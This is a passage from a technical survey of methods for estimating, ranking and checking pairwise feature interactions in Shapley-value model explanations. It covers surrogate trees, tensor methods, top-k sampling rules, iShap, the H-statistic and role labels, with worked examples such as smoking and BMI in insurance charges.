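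Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for games with fewer than 30 features. In larger games, the budget should be far above n for pairs and n² for triples. In their experiments, the correction still improved pair scores with 90 features when the budget was large (e.g. 35,000 coalitions). For triples, it worsened the scores beyond about 30 features, whatever the budget. Replacing SHAP-IQ with SVARM-IQ or KernelSHAP-IQ in this step made no consistent difference.

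The correction is also limited because it uses the same coalitions that trained the trees. If the trees memorise those coalitions, their errors there are close to zero and the correction does almost nothing, however wrong the trees are elsewhere. Using separate coalitions for training and correction would avoid this, but when Thies and colleagues tried it, the scores got worse, apparently because each step had fewer coalitions.

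### The comparison on 54 data sets

The benchmark covers tables, images, film reviews, molecules and artificial games, with 12 to 1,776 features and usually 30 explained predictions per data set. The error measure is the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared true scores, so a method that returned zero for everything would get 1. ProxySHAP generally had the smallest error, often by several orders of magnitude. (A factor of 100 in this measure is a factor of 10 in the typical error of a score.)

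The best method depended on the number of features and the budget:

- With fewer than 30 features, the corrected version of ProxySHAP was usually the better of the two.
- With about 30 to 36 features and a large budget, KernelSHAP-IQ sometimes gave the best pair scores, for example on the ionosphere data.
- With more features, KernelSHAP-IQ soon needed too many coalitions, and the uncorrected trees did best.
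- A plain linear regression on single features and pairs sometimes beat the trees, but its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of features.

The tree settings matter too. On the data sets with more than 1,000 features, 2,000 trees of depth 3 with a lower learning rate did better at every budget than XGBoost's default of 100 trees of depth 6. Deeper trees help only with many coalitions. Searching for the best settings improved the scores further, but it took 1,000 training runs for one prediction (200 settings with five-fold cross-validation).

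There are two reasons to expect ProxySHAP's lead to be smaller in practice. First, ProxySPEX had to use the same default XGBoost trees as ProxySHAP, whereas its usual implementation tunes its own. Second, for every table with more than 25 features, the model being explained was a tree model. Under background filling, tree models produce the kind of condition that a surrogate tree can represent. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this bias and point to their other games. But among the games with known true scores and more than 25 features, only a neural network for molecules and two artificial games did not come from trees.

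The film-review games explain a small language model and have only 14 tokens, so they are weak evidence about long texts. A larger test used CLIP, a model that rates how well a caption fits an image, with 60 to 72 image patches and words per game. Nobody can compute the true scores for games of that size, so Thies and colleagues inserted and deleted the patches and words in order of importance and recorded how the output changed. With 1,000 to 100,000 model runs, uncorrected ProxySHAP did better than ProxySPEX and the regression designed for this task. The correction made the calculation about ten times slower and did not improve the results.

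### Methods based on tensors

Two recent methods arrange the 2^n worths of a game as a tensor, a table with one dimension per feature, and break the calculation into small steps, but they make very different assumptions about the game.

TT-FSI (Kim and Lee, January 2026) assumes no structure in the game but needs the worth of every coalition. It instead uses the structure of the formula for Faith-Shap, the score that fits the game best. Each set's score is its own dividend plus a weighted sum of the dividends of larger sets. Because the weights depend only on the sizes of the two sets, the algorithm can go through the features one at a time and keep just two running counts.

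With 20 features, TT-FSI converts about a million worths into Faith-Shap scores in 8 seconds. The older code in the shapiq package ran out of memory at 16 features, largely because it stored a table of 65,536 × 65,536 numbers that were almost all zero. The 8 seconds don't include computing the worths, which takes about 105 million model runs with 100 background rows. Kim and Lee put the practical limit at about 25 features. TT-FSI is therefore useful for checking other methods on small games, but not for finding pairs in large ones.

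*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) uses a surrogate in its method, TN-SHAP, which first appeared in October 2025. The method requires a function that is linear in each feature separately, possibly after transforming the features, and that factorises into small tensors, for example a chain with one tensor per feature. The size of the links between tensors, called the rank, limits how much information can pass from one part of the chain to the other.

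The order of the features in the chain affects how well the surrogate can fit, because even a sparse set of interactions can need a high rank in some orders. Fifteen separate products of two features need a rank of only 3 if the partners are neighbours in the chain, but a rank of 15 if each pair has one member in the first half of the chain and the other in the second.

TN-SHAP scores a pair by computing its pair difference from four runs of the surrogate, with all other features partly known to the same degree. Repeating this for n − 1 different degrees gives enough equations to solve for the total pair difference at each context size, and the SII is calculated from those totals. For 30 features, this takes 116 surrogate runs per pair instead of evaluating a billion coalitions. Heidari and colleagues report that TN-SHAP was 25 to 1,000 times as fast as KernelSHAP-IQ at similar accuracy,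 using one surrogate for a group of similar inputs. The method sets a removed feature's transformed value to zero, which amounts to using a fixed baseline.

### Pairs that the surrogate misses

All the surrogates can miss a strong pair without any sign that they have. In ProxySHAP, two features get a nonzero score only if they occur on the same path of some tree. A tree of depth 6 has at most 258 combinations of a split and another split above it, so 100 trees can give at most 25,800 pairs a nonzero score. The largest data set in the benchmark has 1,776 features and about 1.6 million pairs, so at least 98% of the pairs get zero whatever the model. A zero may mean that the two features don't interact, or that they never occur on the same path.

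Trees are most likely to miss features that matter only in combination. In the game (a − d) × (b − c) from an earlier section, knowing any one of the four features leaves the average worth unchanged, so no first split on them improves the fit. If these are the only features, the trees will probably find the interaction anyway, because every split has to use one of them, but with 200 features and other effects present, the trees may never split on these four.

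One way to check the surrogate is to run the model on held-out coalitions and compare its outputs with the surrogate's predictions. The coalitions have to be new because boosted trees can fit their training coalitions almost perfectly. They should also use the same background rows as the training coalitions, since a difference in rows would look like a poor fit. Thies and colleagues do something similar for CLIP. They draw 1,000 coalitions and calculate R², the share of the squared worths that the explanation reproduces.

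A small held-out error limits how wrong the scores can be. Heidari and colleagues prove that if the surrogate is never off by more than ε on any coalition, no pair score is off by more than 4ε. A sample can't establish the largest error, but it can estimate the root mean squared error, which also limits the error in the scores. For 30 features and coalition sizes drawn evenly, the weights in the variance formula of Thies and colleagues imply that no pair's SII is off by more than about nine times the root mean squared error. If that error is 0.01, a pair with a score of 0.5 certainly interacts, but a pair with a score of zero could have a true score of up to about 0.09.

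A surrogate can have a high R² and still miss a strong interaction. Suppose each of 30 features adds 1 to a model's output, and the first two together add another 1. This is the model's only interaction, and it is as strong as any single feature's own effect. A surrogate that leaves it out but fits the single features as well as possible still explains 99.2% of the variance among coalitions in which each feature is known half the time. With the version of R² that Thies and colleagues use, which doesn't subtract the average worth, it reaches 99.97%.

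The errors themselves are more informative than their total:

1. Draw 1,000 new coalitions, with each feature known with probability 1/2.
2. Subtract the surrogate's prediction from each worth.
3. For each pair, average these errors, with a plus sign if the coalition contains both members or neither, and a minus sign if it contains one.
4. Multiply the average by 4.

The result estimates the part of the pair's Banzhaf score that the surrogate missed. In the example, it is 1 for the missing pair, while the other 434 pairs get values of around ±0.03 by chance. The estimates for all pairs use the same 1,000 coalitions. The missing pair can be added to the candidates without adding the correction's noise to every other score.

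## Ranking the pairs and deciding where the list ends

Sorting the pairs by the absolute size of their scores gives a ranking, but the scores are usually estimates. Errors matter little far from the cutoff, but near it even a tiny error can change which pairs make the list.

### The gap at the cut

A method can have a lower mean squared error than another and still list the wrong pairs. Suppose a list has room for five of 435 pairs, all with positive scores, and the true scores of the fifth and sixth pairs are 0.22 and 0.20. A method that overestimates every score by 0.05 has a mean squared error of 0.0025, but it lists the right five pairs in the right order. A second method gets every score exactly right except the sixth pair's, which it estimates as 0.23. Its mean squared error is more than a thousand times smaller, but it lists the sixth pair in place of the fifth.

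How many samples it takes to get the cut right depends on the gap. If single samples of the pair difference have a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap between two averages of m independent samples each has a standard error of 0.3 × √(2/m). For the true gap of 0.02 to equal 1.96 standard errors, the usual 95% criterion, we need

m = 2 × (1.96 × 0.3 / 0.02)² ≈ 1,729

Each sample takes four evaluations of the game, so 435 pairs take about 3 million evaluations if they share none. With that many, the fifth pair would come out ahead 97.5% of the time, but a 95% confidence interval for the gap would exclude zero only half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,500 samples per pair.

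Any of the top five pairs could swap places with any of the other 430, so the list depends on 2,150 comparisons. To keep the chance of any false result below 5%, we can allow each comparison an error probability of only 0.05/2,150. This raises the critical value from 1.96 to about 4.23 and the number of samples to about 8,000 per pair, or 14 million evaluations in total.

Halving the gap quadruples the number of samples needed, and no number of samples can separate two pairs that are exactly tied. In *SHAP@k*, Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2023) therefore accept a list if every member's true score is at most a tolerance ε below the true kth score. With ε = 0.02, either of the two pairs could take fifth place.

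### Comparing pairs in the same contexts

The calculation above assumes that the two pairs' errors are independent. If both pairs tend to score high in the same contexts, measuring them in the same contexts cancels part of the error in their difference. For example, if their samples have a correlation of 0.5, half as many samples are enough.

Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, use this for the contributions of single features. They draw a coalition, with every size from 0 to n equally likely, then switch each feature in turn between known and removed. With 30 features, 31 evaluations give one sample for every feature. In their tests, ordinary permutation sampling with the same number of evaluations estimated the contributions about as accurately but made clearly larger errors in choosing the top features.

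They leave pairs to future work, but the same scheme works for SII. It draws the coalition in the same way, then switches every pair of features together as well as each feature alone. The original coalition, the 30 with one feature switched and the 435 with two switched contain all four terms of every pair difference. For each pair, the context formed by the other 28 features has the probabilities SII requires. This is because drawing the coalition's size uniformly is equivalent to drawing a participation probability uniformly between 0 and 1, and ignoring two features doesn't change that probability for the rest.

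One round takes 466 evaluations instead of 1,740. Over 1,729 rounds, the total falls from 3 million to about 800,000, and any positive correlation between the pairs reduces it further.

### Spending samples near the cut

Most pairs score far from the cut and don't need 8,000 samples. Suppose the first four pairs score at least 0.4 and the 429 pairs below the sixth score at most 0.02. Each of these pairs is then at least ten times as far from the nearest pair on the other side of the cut as the fifth and sixth are from each other, so about 80 samples each are enough. Only the fifth and sixth need 8,000, which brings the total down from 14 million evaluations to about 200,000. This is an ideal figure, since nobody knows the gaps in advance, but an adaptive method can estimate them as it samples.

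SHAP@k does this for single features. Applied to pairs, it would work like this:

1. Take a first round of samples for every pair, and compute a confidence interval for each absolute score.
2. Put the k pairs with the highest estimates on a provisional list.
3. Find the listed pair whose interval reaches lowest and the unlisted pair whose interval reaches highest.
4. Stop if the unlisted pair's upper limit is at most ε above the listed pair's lower limit. Otherwise, sample both pairs again and return to step 2.

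On credit data sets, the method needed about a fifth as many samples as waiting until every interval was narrow. Kariyappa and colleagues had lenders in mind, who must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. They therefore rank signed contributions, whereas a list of interactions normally needs absolute values. (If a pair's interval contains zero, the interval for its absolute score runs from zero to the larger of the two limits.)

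Step 4 requires an estimator that can sample one pair at a time. Regressions such as KernelSHAP-IQ estimate all pairs together, so they can use only the stopping rule. Where both separate and shared sampling are possible, a separate sample takes four evaluations for one pair, while a shared sample takes 466 for all 435 pairs. Separate sampling therefore uses fewer evaluations only when fewer than about 117 pairs are still in contention.

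Kolpaczki and colleagues combined the SHAP@k rule with their shared coalitions and counted the evaluations this method used before stopping, with k = 5 and a very strict tolerance. In their largest game, with 20 features, the combined method averaged about 16,400 evaluations, compared with 21,900 for the original SHAP@k and over a million coalitions for exact calculation. But in six of their ten games, every method used more evaluations than there were coalitions. For film reviews with 14 players, the combined method averaged 568,000 evaluations for 16,384 coalitions because it kept drawing the same coalitions. In small games, exact calculation is therefore the better way to choose the top k when scores near the cutoff are close.

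Some methods also try to order the list correctly. StableSHAP, from *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024), tests whether features next to each other in the ranking are in the right order and takes more samples where the answer is unclear. In one example, it stopped sampling the top feature, marital status, after the first 100 samples because its lead was so large. A companion method that uses Kernel SHAP gave more stable rankings but didn't always converge.

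*Top-k Feature Importance Ranking* (Chen, Tang and Allen, 2025) introduced RAMPART, which drops the lower half of the candidates after each round. Starting from 435 pairs, this would leave 217, 108, 54, 27 and finally 13. If every round used the same total number of samples, each of the last 13 pairs would get 33 times as many in the final round as in the first. But a pair dropped early because its estimate was too low by chance never comes back, so the first estimates shouldn't be too rough. The halving also works for pairs, but the rest of RAMPART doesn't suit a single explanation, because it ranks features by refitting models on random parts of the data, and an explanation concerns one model that is already trained.

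Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Interaction Effects of Policy-Augmented Bayesian Networks*, allocate samples among pairs. After a pilot round, they give most of the next samples to the pair whose confidence interval would shrink most. They study models of drug manufacturing in which a coalition's worth is the part of the output's variance that its inputs explain. Their test case has only six inputs and 15 pairs, and a formula gives its worths exactly, so they could check the simulated estimates against reliable scores.

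Except with very small budgets, this gave smaller errors than treating all pairs equally. The two versions also simulated the worths differently, so the allocation may not explain all of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues aimed to estimate every score well, and they say explicitly that they weren't trying to find the strongest interactions. Their rule would keep sampling a noisy pair even if the pair had no chance of making the list. To rank pairs, one would replace that rule with the overlap rule from SHAP@k.

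### Fixed length, minimum effect or significance

A fixed k keeps the list short and makes explanations easy to compare. However, it always returns k pairs, even for a model that only adds up its features, and it can keep one of two practically tied pairs while dropping the other.

With a minimum effect, the list includes every pair whose score exceeds a chosen limit, such as one percentage point of predicted risk. The list is correctly empty for an additive model. Because the limit has no sampling error, deciding whether a pair 0.02 away from it is above or below takes only 864 samples, half as many as comparing two pairs. The drawback is that someone has to justify the limit.

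A significance test checks whether a pair's score differs from zero, but a nonzero score can still be too small to be worth reporting. Gao and Sun observed that almost any pair in a fitted model interacts slightly, so nearly all pairs will pass the test if the computing budget is large enough, and the length of the list will depend mostly on how long the computer ran.

A fourth approach keeps adding interactions as long as they improve the fit enough to justify a longer explanation. The fit should be measured on what the single features leave unexplained, because otherwise the single features dominate the result. In the earlier game with 30 features, a surrogate without the only interaction still explained 99.2% of the variance.

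### iShap: testing pairs and grouping features

The method iShap, by Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, combines a significance test with a trade-off between fit and length. It divides the features into groups and reports one contribution for each group:

1. Run the model many times, with each feature known with probability 1/2.
2. For each pair, sort these runs by whether both features, only one of them or neither is known. Calculate the pair difference from the four averages, and connect the two features if it differs significantly from zero.
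3. Start with every feature in its own group. Keep merging the two connected groups that most reduce the sum below, until no merger reduces it.
4. Compute the Shapley values of a game in which the groups are the players.

The sum in step 3 is

(v of all features − sum of v over the groups)² + λ × number of pairs inside groups

In the two-feature example, the features are worth 4 and 3 separately and 10 together. Keeping them apart gives an error of 3² = 9, and merging them removes the error at a cost of λ, so iShap merges them if λ is below 9. Xu and colleagues used λ = 0.005 on synthetic data. With that setting, a model's only interacting pair forms a group if its dividend exceeds about 0.07. (The error is in squared units of the output, so λ has to change with the output's scale.)

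iShap has been applied to a random forest that predicts whether hospital patients with Covid-19 survive. For one 55-year-old patient, the ordinary contribution of hypertension was in favour of survival, which makes little medical sense. iShap grouped age, hypertension and diabetes together and attributed 18.6 percentage points to their interaction. Both conditions generally lower the predicted chance of survival, but they lower it much less for a 55-year-old than for the mostly older patients in the data.

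### Limits of the iShap test and grouping

Because each feature is known half the time, step 2 tests whether a pair's Banzhaf score is zero. It misses every pair in a majority vote among three features, because the pair differences there average out to zero. The test also depends on the budget, as described above. If outputs have a standard deviation of 0.3 within each of the four sets of runs, an estimated score of 0.1 is just significant at the 1% level with 1,000 runs, as is a score of 0.05 with 4,000 runs.

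Testing many pairs also produces false connections, and Xu and colleagues describe no correction for this. Their synthetic tests used the 1% significance level with up to 100 features. With 100 features, about 50 of the 4,950 pairs would pass the test by chance even if none interacted, giving each feature one false connection on average. These connections are enough to link many unrelated features in long chains, and only the penalty in step 3 then prevents iShap from grouping them.

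Using the test is still much better than leaving it out. When Xu and colleagues included it, the search was faster and the groups' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, improved by 47% for the step-by-step search and by 20% for a search through all permitted groupings.

The grouping can also miss interactions because step 3 fits only the full prediction. In the game (a − d) × (b − c) with all inputs equal to 1, the full coalition and each feature alone are worth 0. Keeping the four features apart therefore fits perfectly, so iShap reports them separately, even though the test in step 2 can detect the pairs.

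Each feature can also belong to only one group. For x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, with all inputs 1 and removed inputs 0, iShap puts all three features in one group if λ is below 0.5. The reader can't tell from this group that x₁ and x₃ don't interact. The iShap paper lists allowing a feature to take part in several interactions as future work.

In the synthetic experiments with up to 10 features, iShap recovered the planted groups more accurately than n-Shapley values did. With more features, n-Shapley values took over ten minutes per explanation to compute. The planted groups never overlapped, which suits iShap because it can't represent overlapping groups.

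In another experiment, the researchers mixed the feature values of two inputs and used each method's explanations to predict the model's output for the mixture. On credit data, iShap reached an R² of 0.9, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for the other methods. But the researchers replaced any mixture that split up one of iShap's groups, because iShap can't make a prediction for those, so the scores don't reflect this limitation. In the published version of the paper, Xu and colleagues (2025) add a user study, which suggests that people find iShap's explanations easier to interpret and more trustworthy.

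For a ranked list of pairs, the connections from step 2 are more useful than the final groups. One can sort them by estimated pair difference, drop those below a minimum effect, and cap the list's length to keep it readable. If a pair's confidence interval includes the minimum effect, marking the pair as undecided is more honest than sampling until the interval falls on one side.

### Ranking pairs across a data set

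To find out which interactions matter to the model as a whole and not just for one prediction, one can average each pair's scores over many inputs, but not with their signs. These are the pair differences for OR and XOR at all four inputs:

| Input | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| (1,0) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| (0,1) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| (0,0) | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |
| Average absolute value | 1/4 | 1/2 |

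Every pair score averages to zero over the explained inputs, whatever the model, if the features are independent and the inputs come from the same data as the background rows. Mixing values from two rows then produces another typical row, so every coalition's worth averages to zero, and the pair scores do too. With dependent features, the average can differ from zero, but it mostly reflects the dependence. For the product x₁x₂, it is twice the covariance of the two features.

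The usual remedy is to average absolute values, as shapviz does. But when the scores are estimates, their random errors then no longer cancel. A pair with no interaction, whose score has a standard error of 0.01 in each prediction, gets an average absolute score of about 0.008, however many predictions one includes. Noisy pairs therefore move up the ranking. Exact scores, such as those for tree models, don't have this problem.

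Averaging absolute values also favours weak but common interactions. An effect of 5 in 1% of the inputs averages 0.05, so it ranks below an effect of 0.06 that occurs in every input. The root mean square reverses the order, giving 0.5 for the rare effect and 0.06 for the common one. It is therefore a better choice for finding rare but serious failures, as is sorting by the largest scores.

One can also define a single game for the whole data set, as Zhao and colleagues do with the variance of the output. If the inputs are independent, each dividend in that game is itself a variance, so it can't be negative and the dividends can't cancel each other. But the result no longer shows whether the features raise or lower the output together.

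### Friedman's H-statistic

The best-known measure of interaction across a data set predates SHAP. Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu published the H-statistic in 2008, defining it through partial dependence. With background filling, this amounts to the worths of single features and pairs, so the statistic can be written in terms of the game:

H² = sum over all inputs of I({i, j})² / sum over all inputs of v({i, j})²

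The numerator squares the pair's dividends, which prevents them from cancelling. The denominator turns the result into a share of the two features' combined effect. For OR, H² is 1/3, so H is about 0.58. For XOR, where neither feature has an effect of its own, H is 1.

This share doesn't measure the absolute size of an interaction. Suppose a model contains an OR of two features and an XOR of two others, with the XOR multiplied by 0.01. The XOR ranks first by H (1 against 0.58), but the OR's average absolute score is 50 times as large (0.25 against 0.005).

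H also evaluates a pair only with all other features removed. If a model outputs the product of three features that are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, knowing two of them doesn't change the expected output. H's numerator and denominator are both zero, so H is undefined. In a fitted model, both will be small random numbers, and their ratio can be high by chance. Such ratios may explain part of H's poor precision for neural networks in Oh's benchmark.

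Leaving out the denominator avoids the problem. Dividing the numerator by the number of inputs and taking the square root gives the root mean square of the pair's dividend, which is in the same units as the model's output.

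## Checking a highlighted pair and reporting it

Anyone who puts a pair on the list should be able to show the model outputs that support it. A few hundred evaluations of the game are usually enough to check whether a pair is reliable, and the checks below start with the one that needs the least computation.

### Four predictions for each pair

Suppose a model predicts medical charges of $42,000 for a smoker with a body-mass index (BMI) of 34, and smoking and BMI top the list of pairs. Keep the person's other features as they are, and fill in smoking and BMI from a few background rows (the numbers are invented):

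| Background row | Both known | Smoking only | BMI only | Neither | Pair difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| non-smoker, BMI 24 | 42,000 | 22,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 |
| non-smoker, BMI 33 | 42,000 | 41,000 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| smoker, BMI 24 | 42,000 | 22,000 | 42,000 | 22,000 | 0 |
| non-smoker, BMI 45 | 42,000 | 47,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 | −3,000 |

The average pair difference is about $3,900, but almost all of it comes from the comparison with a non-smoker of normal weight. The third row contributes nothing because the comparison person also smokes, and the fourth is negative because the comparison person is much heavier. The average is correct, but someone who sees only the average would not guess that the joint effect can be $18,000.

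Twenty rows take 61 model runs, three for each row and one for the prediction with both values known, which is the same for every row. Reading the mixed inputs as well as the numbers can show whether a large difference depends on a combination of values that no real person could have.

These four predictions use only one context, in which all other features are known. If their average is far from the pair's SII, a third feature is probably involved.

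### A new seed and a different removal rule

The next step is to score the shortlist again with new background rows and, if the scores are estimates, new coalitions. Oh did this ten times for a random forest trained on a function with two interacting pairs. The SII of the true pairs varied by 31% of its average size, and any two pairs kept their order in about 89% of comparisons between runs. Oh's own pair score was somewhat more stable, at 27% and 93%, but this could be because it used 200 background rows and SII used 100. A single run with 100 rows isn't enough to tell which of two pairs with similar scores is stronger.

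Changing the removal rule is a harsher test. Oh replaced random background rows with rows similar to the input, a rough form of conditional filling, and compared single-feature rankings on six data sets. The two top-three lists overlapped by 50% to 93%, depending on the data and the number of similar rows. Strongly correlated features, such as latitude and longitude, changed rank the most.

A pair that holds up under both background and conditional filling is easier to defend, but failing under conditional filling alone shouldn't rule a pair out. In Oh's synthetic test with correlated features, conditional filling ranked the true pair first for 79% of the random forest's predictions and 84% of XGBoost's, and background filling did better. If the two rules disagree, the report should include the disagreement and the rule used to compute the published score. For a classifier, repeating the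 analysis on the log-odds scale shows whether the interaction comes only from the conversion to probabilities.

### Testing whether pairs are enough

A list of pairs is misleading if the model mostly combines three or more features at once. A quick test is to add the features in any order, record each feature's change in v, do the same in reverse order, and average each feature's two changes. If no interaction involves more than two features, these averages equal the exact contributions for any starting order. So if two starting orders give different averages, some interaction involves at least three features.

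The earlier game with a dividend of 1 for features 1 and 2 and a dividend of 2.4 for features 3, 4 and 5 shows how this works:

| Order, averaged with its reverse | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Exact contributions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The triple's dividend goes to whichever member joins last. That is feature 5 in one direction and feature 3 or 4 in the other, and the member in the middle gets nothing. Features 1 and 2 get the same result in both directions because neither belongs to an interaction of three or more features, so the test also shows where the larger interactions are. The disagreement is 1.2, half the triple's dividend, and comparing it with the pair scores on the list gives an idea of whether it matters.

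*Shapley Values*, the 2025 paper on paired sampling, has a numerical example with five features, two of which interact only with each other. One feature order and its reverse give the exact contributions of those two, −0.815 and −0.183. The other three get −1.55, 1.48 and 0.34 instead of −1.11, 0.60 and 0.78, though their total is correct. Kernel SHAP with 100 random coalitions and their complements gave −0.859 instead of −0.815 for the first feature, so orders are the better choice for this test.

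With 30 features, one order and its reverse need 60 coalitions, and each further order with its reverse needs 58 more. Two orders can agree by chance despite a lone three-way interaction if the same one of its three features falls in the middle both times, which happens a third of the time. Using five orders and their reverses reduces this to about once in 81 tries and takes 292 coalitions.

As with pair differences, all coalitions should use the same background rows. The result is then exact even with few rows. *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich, 2025) relies on this to explain a neural network that predicts how often drivers make insurance claims. The network is a sum of functions of at most two features each, followed by an exponential. One feature order and its reverse are enough to explain the sum, and explaining 100 predictions with 2,000 background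 rows took 23 seconds on a laptop. This shortcut would fail for the claim frequency itself, because the exponential creates interactions among more than two features. A model that passes the check on one scale but fails it on another probably has the same problem.

Agreement does not prove that there are no larger interactions, although *Shapley Values* treats it as proof. Take the exclusive-or of four features, all equal to 1, with removed features counting as 0. The output is 1 if an odd number of features is known and 0 otherwise, so the changes along any order are 1, −1, 1 and −1. Reversing the order flips the sign of each feature's change, so averaging any order with its reverse gives zero for all four features. This is also the exact answer, yet every triple has a dividend of 4. *PolySHAP* reports a related pattern from its experiments. When the regression used coalitions together with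 their complements, adding four-feature terms to a regression that already had three-feature terms did not change the estimated contributions.

For a pair that matters, it is therefore safer to also compute the pair difference in a few random contexts. The difference is the same in every context unless there are larger interactions. In the exclusive-or of four features, for example, the difference for the first two is −2 when no other feature is known and 2 when the third is known.

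### What a negative score leaves open

A pair can pass all these checks and still be easy to misread. The first section gave two examples with a pair difference of −1/4, OR at (1,1) and AND at (1,0). The features' separate effects show how they differ:

| | OR at (1,1) | AND at (1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the first feature alone | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Effect of the first feature when the second is known | 0 | 0 |
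| Effect of the second feature alone | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| Pair difference | −1/4 | −1/4 |

The features are substitutes in OR, while in AND the second one switches off the first one's effect. Only the third row distinguishes the two cases, and a list of pair scores doesn't include that row.

Positive scores are also ambiguous, because explaining the probability of the opposite class reverses the sign of every score. The two substitutes in OR would then score +1/4. Labeling positive pairs "synergy" and negative ones "redundancy" in a chart is therefore risky.

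### Oh's six labels

Oh's remedy is to give each feature a label that says how it acts in the prediction. The method needs four numbers per feature, averaged over the background rows:

- A is the feature's effect when no other value is known.
- B is its effect when all the others are known.
- C is the effect of all the other features together, without this one.
- D is B − A, the part of the effect that comes from interactions. (Oh's screening step uses the same difference.)

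Two thresholds decide what counts as small. The main one, τ, is the smallest effect worth mentioning, by default a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's output. The feature gets the first label in this table whose condition it meets:

| Label | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | A and B are both within τ of zero | no relevant effect |
| Standalone | D is within τ of zero, or at most 10% of the larger of A and B | same effect alone and in context |
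| Reversed | A and B both exceed τ in size and have opposite signs | the context turns the effect around |
| Amplified | B is larger than A in size | the context strengthens the effect |
| Redundant | C has the same sign as A and is at least half the size of D | the other features supply the lost effect |
| Gated | none of the above | the other features weaken the effect or switch it off |

For the first feature in OR, A is 1/4, B is 0, C is 1/4 and D is −1/4, so the feature is redundant. In AND, C is −1/4 instead, so the first feature is gated. The second feature in AND is amplified, because it lowers the output by 1/4 alone and by 1/2 when the first is known. Two features can therefore have different roles even though their pair score is symmetric.

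To see how certain a label is, Oh draws 300 random resamples of the background rows, applies the rules to each, and reports the most common label and the share of resamples that received it. Oh averages before labelling because, with a majority vote over separately labelled background rows, only 42 to 52% of the labels on fitted models matched those on the true function.

### How well the labels and scores did

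The results in Oh's single-author preprint from August 2026 still need independent confirmation. An earlier version of the work reported that smoking had almost no effect of its own on insurance charges, which Oh now calls an artefact of the old rules. The test functions are simple enough that others could repeat the experiments.

On known functions, the pair scores were almost perfect. Their precision at k was 0.998, no pair without an interaction got a nonzero score, and the correlation with the joint effect calculated by formula was 0.99. SII did equally well. On models fitted to noisy samples of these functions, the dedicated scores were slightly ahead:

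| Fitted model | Oh's pair score | Exact tree algorithm | SII by sampling background rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| XGBoost | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Neural network | 0.86 | not applicable | 0.95 |

Most of the difference came from functions with several interactions, where noise in Oh's score hid the weaker ones. Oh doesn't claim to detect pairs better than existing methods and recommends SII or the exact tree algorithm for detecting them.

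The labels are the new part. In a test where the function determined the right answer, Oh's method labelled 86 to 88% of cases correctly. It was nearly perfect for amplified, reversed and standalone features, but got only 74% of the redundant and 76% of the gated ones right. A baseline that used only the size and sign of Shapley scores got about 50% right overall, and none of the redundant or gated cases. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the baseline apparently counts as wrong whenever it can't decide between those two labels. They made up half the test, so choosing between them at random would have raised the baseline's total to about 75%.

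The same rules also work with Shapley scores. When Oh used the summed contributions and pair scores of the other features in place of C, accuracy was 84 to 91%, depending on the variant. Adding only the sign of the partner's own effect gave the best result, 91 to 94%, and 99% for redundant features. This version requires knowing the partner, but for a pair already on the list, the partner is known. You can therefore interpret a negative score without switching methods, by looking up what the partner does alone.

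In a separate test, 95% of the labels on fitted models agreed with those on the true function. Some of that agreement was easy to reach, because many features in these functions do nothing and only need the label "inactive". The F1 score, averaged with equal weight for every label, was about 0.85. Agreement fell to between 60 and 70% when the threshold τ was a hundredth of the standard deviation instead of a tenth, so a report that uses the labels has to state τ. When one feature nearly duplicated another, XGBoost mostly used one of them, and the other was labeled inactive instead of redundant for 72% of the inputs.

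On four real data sets, Oh compared features whose contributions had the same sign and differed by at most 10%. About half of these matches (45 to 57%) had different labels. For two wines, alcohol contributed 0.170 and 0.175 to the predicted probability, but it acted alone in one and was amplified in the other. The comparison left out inactive features and uncertain labels, which together made up three quarters of the total.

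### Smoking and body mass

Oh's most detailed example is a random forest that predicts medical insurance charges. Among 50 people in the test data, smoking alone raised smokers' predicted charges by about $18,800. Interactions added another $7,200 on average for the seven smokers with a BMI of 30 or more, but subtracted $8,800 for smokers with a lower BMI. Smoking and BMI were by far the strongest pair, with an average absolute score of $3,464, compared with $899 for age and number of children.

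The interaction changes sign because the effect of smoking alone is already an average over the BMIs in the background data. If smoking adds $26,000 to the predicted charge at a BMI of 30 or more and $10,000 below 30, the average effect lies in between, so the interaction has to be positive on one side and negative on the other. The change of sign therefore doesn't show that a lower BMI protects smokers in this model. It is clearer to report that smoking raises the predicted charge by about $16,000 more for people with a BMI of at least 30 than for people below 30.

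As a check, Oh switched each person's smoking status and left everything else unchanged. The change in the prediction correlated at 0.96 with smoking's effect in context. This confirms what the model does, but Oh says it is not evidence of what causes medical costs.

### Ways of showing pairs

A matrix, usually coloured by score, has a cell for every pair, so it also shows which pairs are weak. It works for up to about ten features. Oh's matrices show only the seven features with the largest totals. For 30 features, the reader would have to search 435 cells, so a ranked bar chart of the top ten pairs is easier to read.

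Pairs that share a feature can partly substitute for each other, but a bar chart can suggest that they are separate findings. Richman and colleagues ranked pairs by how much each would improve a claims model without interactions. A driver's bonus-malus level (a score based on past claims) with vehicle brand came first, and bonus-malus level with region came second. Once the model included the top pair, the best one to add next was driver age with bonus-malus level, not the original runner-up.

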